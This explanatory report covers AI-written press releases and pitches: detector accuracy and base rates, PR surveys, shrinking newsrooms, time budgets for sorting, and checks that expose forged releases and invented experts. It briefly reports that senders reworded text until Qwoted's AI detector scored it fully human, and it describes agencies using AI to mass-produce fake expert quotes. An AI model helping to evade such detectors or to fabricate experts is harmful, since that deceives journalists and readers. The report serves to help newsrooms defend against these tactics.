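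One sender can noticeably change such figures. HelloNation, which issues magazine-style marketing articles for local businesses, sent 2,265 of the releases. Pangram labelled 2,198 of them fully AI, which is one in seven of the year's fully AI releases. HelloNation also helps explain why advertising had the highest AI share of any industry, at 64%, compared with 25% for banking and financial services. An editor who rarely hears from such senders will see less AI text than the average suggests.

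Aerts also reports that PRWeb and Newswire.com, which sell cheaper distribution to smaller businesses, had close to double PR Newswire's share. If that refers to the twelve-month figure of 34%, around two thirds of their releases contained AI text. Liang and colleagues, using a quite different method, also found more LLM text on Newswire than on PR Newswire. The rates are therefore likely to vary a good deal between newsrooms, depending on who sends them material.

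### How often detectors are wrong

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists vendors' accuracy claims for AI detectors, including 99.98% for Pangram on AI-generated text and 99.39% for GPTZero. A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a detector, because one that rarely flags human writing as AI may still miss a lot of AI writing, and vice versa.

Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI in independent tests. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts, though that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%. Other products scored lower in a comparison of seven detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing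 Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which gave Pangram 0.982 and GPTZero 0.909. Originality.ai, at 0.897, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

These low rates may not extend to the "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was a mistake. The "AI" label was rarely wrong, but Pangram's false-alarm rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use. Pangram labeled three quarters of its flagged releases "mixed", so the 48% is less certain than the figure for fully AI releases.

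Misses are much more common than false alarms. In the test on abstracts, the researchers had LLMs rewrite human abstracts and counted a miss only when Pangram classified the result as fully human. It missed 26.5% in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, and the rate depended strongly on which version of an LLM did the rewriting. In *Synthetic Sources?*, however, both detectors caught every AI text, probably because those texts were written entirely by AI, while a rewritten abstract keeps much of the original author's content and perhaps some of the phrasing. Most flagged releases also mix human and AI text, so their miss rate may be closer to the one for abstracts. But a release of 500 words or more gives a detector more text to analyze than an abstract does.

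Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), an audit of newspaper articles, reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero called 108 of the AI-labelled articles human and ten of the human-labelled articles AI or mixed, so the two detectors disagreed on about one article in eight.

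### Why the two estimates disagree

Aerts objects to estimating AI use for a whole population from word frequencies, and argues that earlier studies, including the one by Liang and colleagues, overestimated it. Part of this objection is clearly right. The method's own tests show a bias of two to three points, and if PR people picked up words that LLMs favour, the method would count those words as LLM text. Pangram ran its detector over the PR Newswire releases from the Liang study and combined the results with its own count.

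In August 2025, 22% of releases contained AI text. If about half the text in a typical flagged release was AI-written, as the median suggests, then roughly 11% of all release text was. Liang and colleagues had estimated 16.5% almost a year earlier, or about 13% after correction for the known bias. For both estimates to be right, AI use would have had to fall while PR people were reporting more of it, so at least one of the methods must be inaccurate.

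Pangram could equally be the source of the error. If it missed a third of the AI text, it would report 11% when the true share was 16.5%, and it did miss about a third of the rewritten abstracts in the life sciences.

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct its count with a standard formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Pangram flagged 48% of press releases from June 2026 as containing AI text. If it catches 90% of releases with AI text and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share is about 53%. If it catches only 65% and hardly ever raises a false alarm, as with the abstracts, the true share is about 74%. Nobody has published its detection and false-alarm rates for press releases, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

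Pangram sells its detector, so it gains from news that AI text is spreading and from the claim that a method whose code anyone can download gives the wrong answer. Its count still deserves some trust, because it is large and independent tests support its low false-alarm rate. The direction of change is more reliable than the level. If Pangram missed a similar proportion of AI text throughout the year, the doubling would be real even if both estimates were too low. But that proportion may have changed, because PR people change models and the test on abstracts found that misses vary with the model.

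### What a flag means for one release

An editor who runs a detector on a single release instead needs to know how likely a flag is to be right. That depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a human text gets flagged, but also on how much of the text being checked is AI-written. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by someone who moderates a community for romance readers, VeryFinePrint (2026) mistakenly takes Pangram's advertised false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a one in 10,000 chance of being human.

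The table shows results for a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of releases with AI text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It covers 10,000 releases from senders who use AI often and 10,000 from senders who rarely do.

| | 48% use AI | 2% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with AI text | 4,800 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,320 | 180 |
| Human releases | 5,200 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 52 | 98 |
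| Chance that a flag is right | 99% | 65% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but when few senders use AI, there are so many human-written releases that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If counting "mixed" labels raised that rate to 5%, the chance that a flag is correct would be 94% in the first column and 27% in the second. With a false-alarm rate as low as Pangram's on abstracts, almost every flag would be correct in both.

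Anyone who screens incoming text with a detector, as the expert-comment platform Qwoted does, should expect some AI text to get through. In the first column, the detector passes 5,628 releases, and 480 of them, about one in twelve, contain AI text. If it caught only 65% of such releases, the proportion would be one in four.

A newsroom can measure its own false-alarm rate by running the detector on releases it received before November 2022, when almost any flag must be a mistake. VeryFinePrint did this with stories from a fiction website and found no false alarms, but noted that a detector may have memorized old public texts in training. Unpublished pitches that journalists received by email before that date make a better test. If a newsroom runs 300 of them and gets no flags, the detector's false-alarm rate is probably below 1%.

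A correct flag shows that somebody used AI to write a text, but not whether its claims are true. A detector would not have flagged the quotations that Mark wrote for executives, the Friends Provident releases or the Press Association's misdated tax-credit figure, because they all date from before LLMs. It may flag an accurate earnings statement that a company asked an LLM to tidy up. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Pangram set out to measure whether releases with AI text contain more errors.

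Flagging AI text is also of little use for deciding which releases to check. Nearly half of those on the largest American newswire contain it, so a reporter would still have about half the releases to check and would miss forgeries written by hand. Flags may help identify bulk senders such as HelloNation, whose releases are nearly all fully AI-generated, but reporters could identify these senders just as well by name.

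### What PR people report about themselves

Surveys don't require detecting AI-written text, but they depend on respondents being candid. PR Newswire has asked about AI in release writing three years in a row. The 2024 result comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing education site, and the 2025 result from PR Newswire's *Global State of the Press Release Report* (2025). Everything-PR's *PR Newswire Press Release Report* (2026) summarises the latest survey.

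| Survey | Respondents | All | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 665 in the US and Canada | 26% | 26% |
| August–September 2025 | 985 in 19 countries and territories | 57% | 48% |
| September–October 2026 | 1,016 in 30 countries | 70% | 65% |

The figures 26%, 57% and 70% do not form one series because the 2024 survey covered only the United States and Canada. In 2025 PR Newswire added Europe and Asia, where use was higher, and warned that comparisons with earlier years might not be feasible. The added regions account for nine of the 31 points between 26% and 57%. The North American column is a fairer comparison and still shows use rising to two and a half times its earlier level in two years, although each survey probably reached a different group of people.

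The question is also broad. In 2025 PR Newswire asked whether people used generative AI for "any aspect" of their release content, so someone who corrects spelling with ChatGPT counts the same as someone who has it write the whole text. In the 2024 survey, 26% of respondents used AI. Of those, 49% wrote headlines with it, 41% wrote body copy and 41% proofread. Body copy is most of what a word count or a detector measures, and only about 11% of all respondents used AI to write it.

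Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs accounted for 16.5% of the text on PR Newswire that September. That is hard to reconcile with 11% of people using AI for body copy, and not all of them for every sentence. The gap supports Pangram's view that the word-frequency estimate was too high, but not decisively, because the survey counted people and a few busy agencies may send a large share of the releases. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit using AI.

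By 2026, according to Everything-PR, the most common use of AI was to produce an outline or first draft. PR people also used it to write versions for different audiences and to add pull quotes, the short remarks by executives that reporters are most likely to copy. These figures don't show whether the executives saw their quotes before they went out.

Muck Rack's overall figure for AI use at work has stayed flat, at about three in four PR professionals, while Pangram's share of releases with AI text has risen. The two findings are compatible because people who already used AI for research or social media posts may have started using it for releases, or used it for more of them.

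### Whether there are more releases

This evidence doesn't show whether newsrooms receive more releases than before. Faster writing makes an increase plausible, but a company still needs something to announce, and newswires charge for distribution. PR Newswire analysed more than 300,000 releases that it distributed between August 2024 and July 2025, but gives no figure for other years. Pangram's total of 178,672 covers roughly the following twelve months, but only in English, so the lower total doesn't mean that the number fell. Liang and colleagues collected releases from three newswires over different periods, so their counts don't provide a yearly series either.

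Widespread use of AI does not always go with plans to send more press releases. In Asia-Pacific, where 63% of PR people already used AI for releases, only 60% expected in the 2025 survey to send at least as many in the coming year. In the region covering Europe, the Middle East and India, 91% did. The 60% and 91% include people who planned no change.

There is better evidence that releases have become longer. Pangram found that the median length on PR Newswire rose 15% in twelve months, from 488 words to 562. In July 2026, releases it labelled as containing AI text were typically 601 words long, compared with 521 for those it labelled human. Even the releases labelled human were longer than the median for all releases a year earlier, so AI may not be the whole explanation, although the detector may have missed AI text in some of them.

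An editor can check whether one newsroom is receiving more press material by counting the releases and pitches that reached a shared inbox in the same month of several years, including one before ChatGPT. The count should include the spam folder, because spam filters change over time, and should leave out duplicates.

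## Budgeting time for sorting and checking

More press material leaves less time for checking, mainly because staff have to sort it during the same working day. People in the trade also argue that AI has made careless pitches read as well as careful ones, so editors can no longer discard the bad ones at a glance, and that a pitch tailored to one reporter takes longer to recognise as irrelevant. Counts of pitches and newsroom staff support the point about sorting indirectly, since they don't measure the hours spent on it. The arguments about fluent and tailored text rest on reasoning and a few people's accounts.

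### What journalists say about their inboxes

The broadest figures come from Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,899 people in 19 markets in January and February. Most received more than 50 pitches a week, and 72% considered at most a quarter of those relevant to their audience and beat. For story ideas, 66% relied on PR material and 45% on social media. Shrinking budgets, staff cuts and heavier workloads were among the year's biggest challenges for 49%, up from 29% in 2025, according to RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption*. Cision changed several questions between the two surveys, so some of that increase may come from the wording.

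*Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026), written for Cision in the trade paper *Press Gazette*, also reports that 53% opposed receiving AI-generated pitches or releases, 25% were neutral and 21% were in favour. Journalists who oppose them may still use them, and can refuse only the ones they recognise.

Muck Rack's 2026 survey ran at about the same time, from 30 January to 2 March. MediaPost's *Journalists Sound Off* gives the sample as 897 journalists, most of them in the United States, and reports that 88% delete irrelevant pitches. According to PR Daily's *Journalists want your help, but say most pitches miss the mark*, 47% said that pitches were seldom or never relevant to their work. In the same survey, 51% said that between 1% and 10% of their published stories had started with a pitch, and 14% said that none had. About two thirds of these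 journalists therefore get at most a tenth of their stories from pitches. Cision's 66% is the share of journalists who look to PR material for ideas, so it doesn't measure how many stories result.

Neither Cision nor Muck Rack drew a random sample. Cision emailed the people listed in its own media database, which includes influencers and bloggers, and also invited users of a PR Newswire service for journalists. PR people use databases like this to find recipients, so respondents probably get more pitches than unlisted reporters do. Cision sells media monitoring and press release distribution, and Muck Rack sells software for finding journalists and tracking coverage, so both benefit from a finding that most pitches reach the wrong person.

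Muck Rack's survey is evidence against the idea that most reporters have no time to check anything. In *2026年全球新闻业现状报告* (2026), a Chinese site's reposting of Muck Rack's report, 18% of journalists said they always had enough time to meet their standards, 39% said they often did, and 15% said they rarely or never did. However, journalists set those standards themselves and may have lowered them. The survey also left out people who had already lost their jobs, and 62% of those still employed said their responsibilities had grown.

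### Fewer people to share the work

If half the reporters leave and senders switch to those who remain, the number of pitches per reporter can double even if the total stays the same. At least in the United States, the evidence that staff numbers have fallen is much stronger than the evidence that the number of releases has risen.

In June 2026, Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* put the country at 7.8 "local journalist equivalents" per 100,000 residents, down from roughly 40 in 2002. The unit adjusts for part-timers and for people who write for several outlets. The 81% fall is approximate because the 2026 figure comes from the database of Muck Rack, which did not exist in 2002. The 2025 figure was 8.2, but Rebuild Local News and Muck Rack have since refined the method and advise caution when comparing the two years.

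Newspapers account for much of the loss. American newspapers employed an estimated 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,550 twenty years later, according to Northwestern University's Medill School (Fortune, 2025). These totals include staff who aren't journalists. Medill's next count, Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), reports that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, while 75 new outlets opened over the past year. The *Southern Illinoisan*, a regional daily, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

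Larger papers are cutting staff too. The McClatchy chain laid off more than 90 unionised staff at 17 publications in September, about 30% of its unionised workforce, according to the Associated Press report *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026). The union said that Tacoma, in Washington state, would no longer have a journalist dedicated to city hall, county government or local schools. A release from Tacoma's city hall will now reach someone who doesn't follow the council and will find it harder to notice what the release leaves out.

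PR trade publishers often express the imbalance as a ratio. Everything-PR's *6 PR People for Every Journalist* (2026) uses government employment data to calculate that there are 6.4 PR professionals for every American reporter. Many people who work in PR never pitch a journalist, so the ratio overstates how many people are pitching each reporter.

### A worked time budget

Verification capacity is the number of checks of a given quality that a newsroom can do in the time its staff have. For press material, that time is whatever remains after sorting:

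minutes of checking per story = (total minutes − first look at every pitch − closer reading of the promising ones) ÷ stories published

Suppose a small newsroom receives 100 pitches a week. An editor spends one minute on each, finds 25 relevant and reads those for five minutes each. The newsroom then spends an hour checking each of the five stories it publishes. That takes 100 + 125 + 300 = 525 minutes, or eight and three quarter hours. These figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

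Now keep the 525 minutes fixed and change the inbox.

| Week's pitches | First look | Closer reading | Left for checking | Per story, if five run | Stories that can have a full hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 25 relevant | 100 | 125 | 300 | 60 | 5 |
| 200, of which 50 relevant | 200 | 250 | 75 | 15 | 1 |
| 200, of which 25 relevant | 200 | 125 | 200 | 40 | 3 |
| 100, of which 25 relevant and 25 more look relevant | 100 | 250 | 175 | 35 | 2 |

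If pitches double and the same share is relevant, 15 minutes remain to check each story, which is enough for a phone call if somebody picks up. If all the extra pitches are irrelevant, 40 minutes remain, because irrelevant pitches take less time to sort. Each one takes a minute, which reduces checking time by 12 seconds for each of the five stories. A relevant pitch takes six minutes, or 72 seconds per story. If one pitch in four is relevant, sorting about 233 pitches a week would use the newsroom's whole time budget and leave none for checking.

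The last column shows the other choice: keep the hour of checking per story and publish fewer stories. In the second row, the newsroom would run one story instead of five. Readers may not lose much, because a company that has paid for wide distribution will get its announcement out anyway, and the editor can fill the gap with a story that needed no release. But a village hall appeal or a charity's new clinic may have no other outlet. An editor can also divide the time unevenly, spending the full hour on one story and under four minutes on each of the other four, provided those four could do little damage if they were wrong.

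The model has the editor looking at every pitch, but many journalists don't. Half of the journalists in Muck Rack's survey seldom or never respond to pitches, according to the PR agency blogger Borges in *Examining Muck Rack's "State of Journalism in 2026" Report*. Everything-PR (2026) cites data from the PR software firm Propel in which reporters answered 3.43% of about 400,000 pitches. An editor who stops reading after 225 minutes, however many pitches are waiting, will always have 300 minutes left for checking, but will miss some good stories among the unread pitches. More material reduces checking time only if the newsroom lets sorting take longer.

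The burden also depends on who does the sorting. At 50 pitches a week, the same assumptions give a reporter a little under two hours of sorting, or about 5% of a 37.5-hour week. That is a nuisance but probably not why stories go unchecked, since checking was already patchy in the Cardiff study, long before LLMs. Sorting becomes a serious burden when one editor handles the inbox for a whole desk, or on busy days. In *Pulling up the journalism drawbridge* (Mendel, 2026), Jack Mendel, a former reporter who now works in PR, recalls getting up to 200 emails on some days and more than 500 on the day of a British budget.

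A newsroom can replace the assumed minutes with its own measurements. For a week, everyone who handles press material records the time they spend on first looks, closer reading and checking, along with the number of stories published. The week shouldn't include a budget or an election. Freelancers and night editors need to take part too, because they may do much of the sorting.

### When good writing no longer shows effort

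When Mark was writing releases in Antwerp, recipients could infer that somebody had spent time on a clear, specific text, and senders with nothing to announce would seldom bother. Now that an LLM can do the writing, recipients can no longer infer that somebody spent time on it.

Suppose an editor gets 100 pitches from unknown senders, 20 of which deserve attention, and closely reads only the well-written ones. Before LLMs, 18 of the 20 good pitches and 10 of the 80 poor ones might have passed this filter, so 64% of the 28 pitches the editor read would have been worth the time. If senders use LLMs to polish nearly every pitch, all 20 good ones and 70 of the poor ones might pass, and only 22% of the 90 would be worth reading. At five minutes each, the reading would take 450 minutes instead of 140, though the editor would also see two good pitches that would once have been rejected for poor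 writing.

The evidence that this has happened is testimony. For *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, Waugh (2026) interviewed managers at Qwoted, a service where reporters ask for expert comment and PR people reply. Shelby Bridges, its head of user experience, said that low-quality content grew rapidly as soon as ChatGPT came out. Qwoted now deals with more than 15 violations a day and stops another 50 would-be clients from signing up. Its business depends on reporters trusting its vetting, so it has reason to stress how much it removes. But Pangram's *How journalists feel about citing AI-generated PR, according to data* (2026) gives a similar account of HARO, an older service of the same kind that was flooded with AI-generated pitches and now limits them.

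In January 2026, the Australian PR platform Medianet surveyed 803 journalists. Its report, *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals*, found that 48% of those who use AI believe they can "almost always" tell when AI wrote a pitch. In the same group, 78% said such pitches lowered their trust in PR content. If they are right about their skill, recognizable AI writing gives editors a quick signal to replace one they have lost. But the skill is self-reported, and reporters rarely learn which AI pitches they missed.

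Qwoted offered its users a tool for detecting AI text but later restricted it for people who pitch because, according to chief executive Dan Simon, dishonest senders were rewording their text until it scored 100% human. This suggests that detectors are more likely to flag a charity volunteer who pastes in a chatbot's first draft than a fraudster who has edited one.

Good writing was never a sign of truth, but it did give editors a rough guide to which unknown senders were serious.

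### Pitches written for one reporter

Reporters look mainly for relevance. In Cision's survey, 79% said they were more likely to consider a pitch that suited their beat or audience, and 82% rejected pitches that didn't. Fewer (27%) rejected pitches that felt like mass emails. One respondent loved it when PR people referred to past stories and offered new angles on them.

An opening remark about a reporter's latest article used to show that a person had read the article and thought the pitch was related to it. When an LLM writes the remark, an irrelevant pitch may pass the first look and get the five-minute reading. In the last row of the table, 25 irrelevant pitches do so, and the time for checking falls from 60 minutes a story to 35, even though the inbox is no fuller.

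So far, only plausible numbers support this argument. A single year's survey can't show whether irrelevant pitches have become harder to spot, and the 72% in Cision's survey suggests that journalists still recognise many of them. Better software might also reduce the number of irrelevant pitches an editor receives by matching pitches to beats more accurately, if PR people use it to choose recipients and not just to write flattering pitches.

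### Sorting rules and what each one costs

**Known senders first.** The editor starts with people who have been reliable before and reads the rest if time allows. This is quick because the sender's name is visible before the email is opened. Mendel describes an award-winning technology journalist who had started ignoring PR people they didn't know, especially anyone with a Gmail address. A tenants' group is likely to use a Gmail address. The rule also favours senders who pitch often, mostly companies with PR staff. A sender's past reliability is also weak evidence about the person they are promoting. Simon told Waugh that Qwoted had come across real agencies representing fake experts.

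Under **risk of harm first**, the editor asks what would happen if a claim were false and spends checking time accordingly. A release about a cancer drug gets an hour of checking, and one about a café opening gets a call to the café. This makes the best use of checking time but saves no sorting time, since somebody has to read each pitch to judge the risk. It also lets minor falsehoods through. Friends Provident's "ant hills" story would have ranked as harmless, although it was meant to sell a pension. To limit this, the newsroom can publish low-risk items as short notices that attribute every claim to the sender.

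An editor can block mass pitches by filtering out emails that carry an unsubscribe link or came through a distribution list. Many journalists would welcome this, and in Muck Rack's survey 62% preferred a one-to-one email, according to the University of Minnesota. But the filter catches only undisguised mass mailings. It would block councils, hospitals and universities that openly send one notice to everybody, and miss a marketing agency that uses an LLM to make 500 copies look personal. Any newsroom that adopts this rule needs a list of exempt public bodies and someone to keep it up to date.

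The 53% of Cision's respondents who oppose AI-generated material might prefer a ban on AI text. But a ban would remove close to half of what arrives from PR Newswire, by Aerts's count, and would punish small organisations for using cheap writing help. Simon was surprised to hear reporters say they didn't mind a real expert running their own comments through GPT.

**AI sorting.** Software can take over all of the first look. The journalist in Mendel's account uses Claude Duet, an AI agent from Anthropic, to flag urgent emails and sort pitches. The journalist wrote that once it has learned their preferences, they might never "look at a pitch email again" until an editor had commissioned the story. In the second row of the table, handing over the first look would free 200 minutes and raise checking time from 15 to 55 minutes a story.

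The prospect alarms Mendel, who makes a living from pitching small startups, but his objections are reasonable. A tool that learns from a reporter's past choices will keep selecting the same kinds of story, and if the reporter stops choosing, it has nothing new to learn from. The journalist expected that knowing a reporter personally would no longer get a pitch past the filter, and was sending PR people's calls to voicemail. Meeting someone at a conference still helped, but conferences cost money, so this too favours larger organisations. Senders will presumably learn to write for the filter, as some of Qwoted's users did for its detector.

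An editor can estimate how many good pitches the tool rejects by reading a random sample of its rejections. Suppose it rejects 150 of the week's 200 pitches, including five stories the newsroom would have wanted. Reading 20 of the rejected pitches takes 20 minutes, or four minutes of checking per story. The sample has about a 48% chance of including none of the five, so finding none in one week is weak evidence that the tool is working well. If the tool makes mistakes at the same rate every week, the chance of finding none in four weekly samples is only about 5%.

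The same routine works for any of these rules, but it matters most for those that sort by sender's name. AI has made it easier for a tenants' group to write a release as readable as a property developer's, but that doesn't help if the editor never opens the email. If a newsroom that puts known senders first also opens ten randomly chosen emails from strangers each week, this will take between 10 and 60 minutes, depending on how many are worth reading closely. In the example, that is at most 12 minutes of checking per story.

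## Checking that the sender and the quoted expert are real

An editor who opens a stranger's email and likes the story still has to find out who sent it and whether the expert quoted in it exists. The checks work best in this order:

1. Contact the organisation named on the release, using a phone number or address from somewhere else, and ask whether it issued the text.
2. Look up the organisation in an official register.
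3. Ask the expert's employer to confirm the job, and the body that awarded the qualification to confirm that.
4. Speak to the expert live, by phone, by video or in person.

Reporters call a quoted doctor last, after finding the name on the medical register, because a pleasant call alone does little to show that the person is a real doctor.

### Calling the company named on the release

On 22 November 2016 a forger sent out a press release in the name of Vinci, a large French construction group. Two journalists on the news agency Bloomberg's Speed Desk in Paris published headlines from it between 16:06:04 and 16:07, according to the French market regulator, the AMF (2019). The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021) reproduces the false headlines that Vinci would revise its accounts for 2015 and the first half of 2016 after an internal audit, had dismissed its finance director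 and expected a net loss. Vinci's shares fell by more than 18% before recovering to close nearly 4% down, the AMF (2017) found.

The forger had put the release on an imitation of Vinci's website with the wrong contact details, according to iMediaEthics' *Fake News costs Bloomberg News $5.5 million*, so ringing the contact in the release would not have helped. Ringing Vinci's press office on a number from an older release probably would have, because a company knows whether it has just sacked its finance director. That call would have taken a few minutes, but Bloomberg published in less than a minute. News agencies compete to be first, so an editor has to decide in advance which announcements are too damaging to publish without a call.

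The AMF, France's financial regulator, says it fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing information it should have known was false, and that the fine was reduced to €3 million on appeal. In Reuters' *France's AMF watchdog fines Bloomberg 5 million over Vinci hoax*, a Bloomberg spokesman objects that the regulator never found the hoaxer and punished a news organisation that was doing its best. The complaint has some force, but the forger needed an agency to repeat the text, because few investors would have seen it on an imitation website.

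A release on a newswire is evidence only that somebody with an account submitted it. In September 2021, the newswire GlobeNewswire distributed a forged release announcing that Walmart would let customers pay with Litecoin, a minor cryptocurrency. Reuters, CNBC and Bloomberg all covered it at first, and Litecoin rose by as much as 33%, according to Bloomberg News' *Walmart, GlobeNewswire probe fake statement on crypto deal* (2021). Walmart (2021) replied that it had no relationship with Litecoin. GlobeNewswire blamed a fraudulent user account, according to Fox Business' *GlobeNewswire blames Walmart-Litecoin fakery on 'fraudulent user account'* (2021). GlobeNewswire withdrew the release and added authentication steps, according to its statement in GOBankingRates' *Phony Litecoin-Walmart Partnership Announcement Has Fraud To Blame as Prices Tumble*.

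One clue was the release's contact email, which used the domain walmart-corp.com, registered only the month before, according to Crypto News Australia's *Fake News Alert*. Anyone can look up a domain's registration date in about a minute, although a patient forger can register one a year ahead. A call to Walmart's press office would have confirmed that the release was fake.

Calling the sender confirms only who issued a text. In May 2026 the *Sun*, the *Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and several other titles ran a picture of Thai policemen who had supposedly caught a drug dealer by dressing in drag and joining a dance troupe. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that the picture came from the police station's own Facebook page, but that somebody had used AI to add the costumes and a female dancer. A reporter who confirmed that the page belonged to the police would still have got the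 story wrong.

Well-documented cases of somebody using AI to forge a big company's announcement are hard to find. The nearest recent equivalent may be a campaign by the agency SignalTheNews, which got wide coverage in the British national and regional press for a story about lottery winners who had lost their tickets. According to Waugh (2026), in *Named*, the winners do not appear to exist, and the agency shares its website design with two others that have also sent out doubtful case studies. It is unclear whether AI wrote the story.

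The scarcity makes some sense. An LLM would have saved the Vinci forger an hour of writing at most, and the hard parts were building the website and getting a news agency to run the story. LLMs are far more useful to people who need many fakes because each one earns very little.

### Why companies invent experts

Most invented experts exist to earn a link from a news site. Search engines treat a link from a well-known one as a sign that the linked page is worth showing, so a shop that gets one may appear higher in the results. Trying to rank higher is called search engine optimisation (SEO). Google also assesses what it calls experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, so a recipe site, for example, does better with a named cook who has a record in cookery. According to Waugh (2025), in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*, some sites invent the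 cook and then get newspapers to quote this fake expert.

A former employee of Peaches and Screams, a London sex shop, told Waugh that the owners wanted press quotes to build their reputation with Google, and that staff knew some of the shop's experts did not exist. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne of the marketing company Gentoo Media gave a conference talk on how to create fake people for this purpose. She argued that a casino, unlike a flower shop, can't easily find somebody to put a name to its articles. When Google announced penalties for invented author profiles in May 2025, Byrne took this as proof that profiles affect ranking, so the penalties may have encouraged some marketers to invent them.

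Companies can now supply such quotes in bulk. According to Waugh's *Virtual reality* (2025), Laura Purkess, the *Sun*'s consumer editor, described a PR contact with no surname or agency who often sent three or more finished comments on almost any subject within an hour of a request.

Staff at Qwoted distinguish several kinds of fake expert, and different checks expose them. Some are invented by a real company or by an agency that is itself a front. Others are real people who lack the expertise they claim, or who have expertise in one field and comment on another. Qwoted's Shelby Bridges also told Waugh about business owners who hand their account to an assistant, who then uses ChatGPT to answer questions without knowing the subject.

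| What is fake | An example | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The person | "Rebecca Leigh" of Academized, an essay-writing company, which admitted that the name and photo were not real | Live conversation |
| The person and the agency | An agency with an unfinished website and nobody behind it | Register |
| The expertise | A gut-health expert who appears to be a businessman with an online shop | Issuing body |
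| The field | An e-commerce expert at a carpet company advising on pest control | Search for the person's other quotes |
| The authorship | A real owner whose assistant pastes in ChatGPT's answers | Live conversation with detailed questions |

To see how often fake experts get into print, Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, took the 50 most recent articles containing phrases such as "expert warns" from each of the *Sun*, *Mirror*, *Express*, *Daily Mail* and *Daily Star*. In 24 of the 250 articles (just under 10%), the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was not named. An unnamed expert may still be real, and Waugh and Ponsford chose these titles because all five had published likely fakes before. The rate is probably lower across the British press as a whole, but it could easily be the same on a lifestyle desk that relies on emailed comment.

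### Registers, employers and issuing bodies

Looking up a company takes a few minutes. In Britain, a reporter can compare the email with the company's entry at Companies House, the official register, which gives its legal name, address and directors. Checking the agency that sent the pitch is less conclusive. The two British trade bodies for PR, the CIPR and the PRCA, publish searchable lists of members, and in January 2026 they urged journalists to use them (Waugh, 2026, *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation*). Membership is voluntary, so many honest PR people will be missing from both.

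In its guide for journalists, Qwoted suggests treating a company website with no named staff, no postal address and only a web form for contact as a warning sign, though a small honest business may have all of these faults. A company that passes these checks can still invent its spokespeople. Global Work and Travel is a real travel business, but it admitted to Waugh and Ponsford that its widely quoted travel writer, Jessie Chambers, was an "editorial byline" and not an individual. David Higgerson, chief content officer of the *Mirror*'s publisher, Reach, told them that even established agencies his titles trusted had sent fake quotes.

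The expert therefore needs a separate check. Byline Times (2023) reported that "Dr Charlotte Cremers", who claimed to be a London GP, was the first to answer a request for comment that a PR person had placed on the service ResponseSource. The answers about health looked plausible, but the outlet found no Cremers on the General Medical Council's register, which must list every practising doctor in Britain. The *Sun* and the *Express* both quoted Cremers, and their reporters could have done the same search before publication.

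Reporters should ask the awarding body whether an expert holds a qualification, because a certificate can be forged. The FCA's *Final Notice*, a decision of the British financial regulator, concerns a Mr King who fabricated two statements of professional standing to convince the firm he worked for that he had passed the Chartered Insurance Institute's exams. A forgery that can fool a financial firm can fool a reporter who is short of time. Online directories are also unreliable, even for real firms. The consumer group Which? examined 43 advice firms that claimed in directories to employ certified financial planners, and 27 of them had no adviser with the certificate, according to Marr's *Advisers are misleading public on qualifications*.

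Employers can confirm or contradict the rest of a CV. A detailed life story is convincing, but it also gives a checker more places to call. The finance writer Sadie Ann Williamson claimed to have worked for Deloitte in Sydney and Auckland and to have coached at an Auckland rugby club. Both Deloitte and the club told Press Gazette that they had no record of anyone by that name, according to Rijo (2026), in *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist*.

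These checks are weakest where no official body decides who is an expert. Nobody licenses gut-health or perfume experts, and British law protects the title "clinical psychologist" but not "psychologist". An expert may also belong to a foreign register that the reporter can't read. Searching a register for a name won't expose an impostor who uses the name of someone listed there.

### Speaking to the expert

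In reactions gathered by Press Gazette, Tom Parry, a former *Daily Mirror* correspondent, called phoning or meeting an expert the most failsafe check. It works because most invented experts have nobody to answer the phone. Barbara Santini, supposedly a London psychologist, appeared in *Vogue*, the *Telegraph*, the *Guardian* and many other titles. Waugh asked to speak to her in 2025 and was told she was "unable to take calls". Waugh found no Santini on the professional registers of psychologists, and nobody using the name ever supplied a qualification.

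Waugh's team set a harder test for "Rebecca Leigh", who had offered a comment on the carbon footprint of avocados. They asked for a photo of her with a hand in front of her face, which was then difficult to make with an image generator, and the emails stopped. Image tools have since improved, so such a photo is no longer reliable evidence that a person is real, but a refusal to send one would still be a reason for suspicion.

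Some reporters now phone every source. Rosie Taylor, a freelance journalist, once received three nearly identical comments with identical headshots at the same time. She now accepts emailed comments only from experts or press offices she knows, or after a call. When a call is impossible, an email from the expert's hospital or university account is a reasonable substitute. A news agency recently asked Holly Pither, who owns a PR firm, to have a client email it directly to confirm an approved comment.

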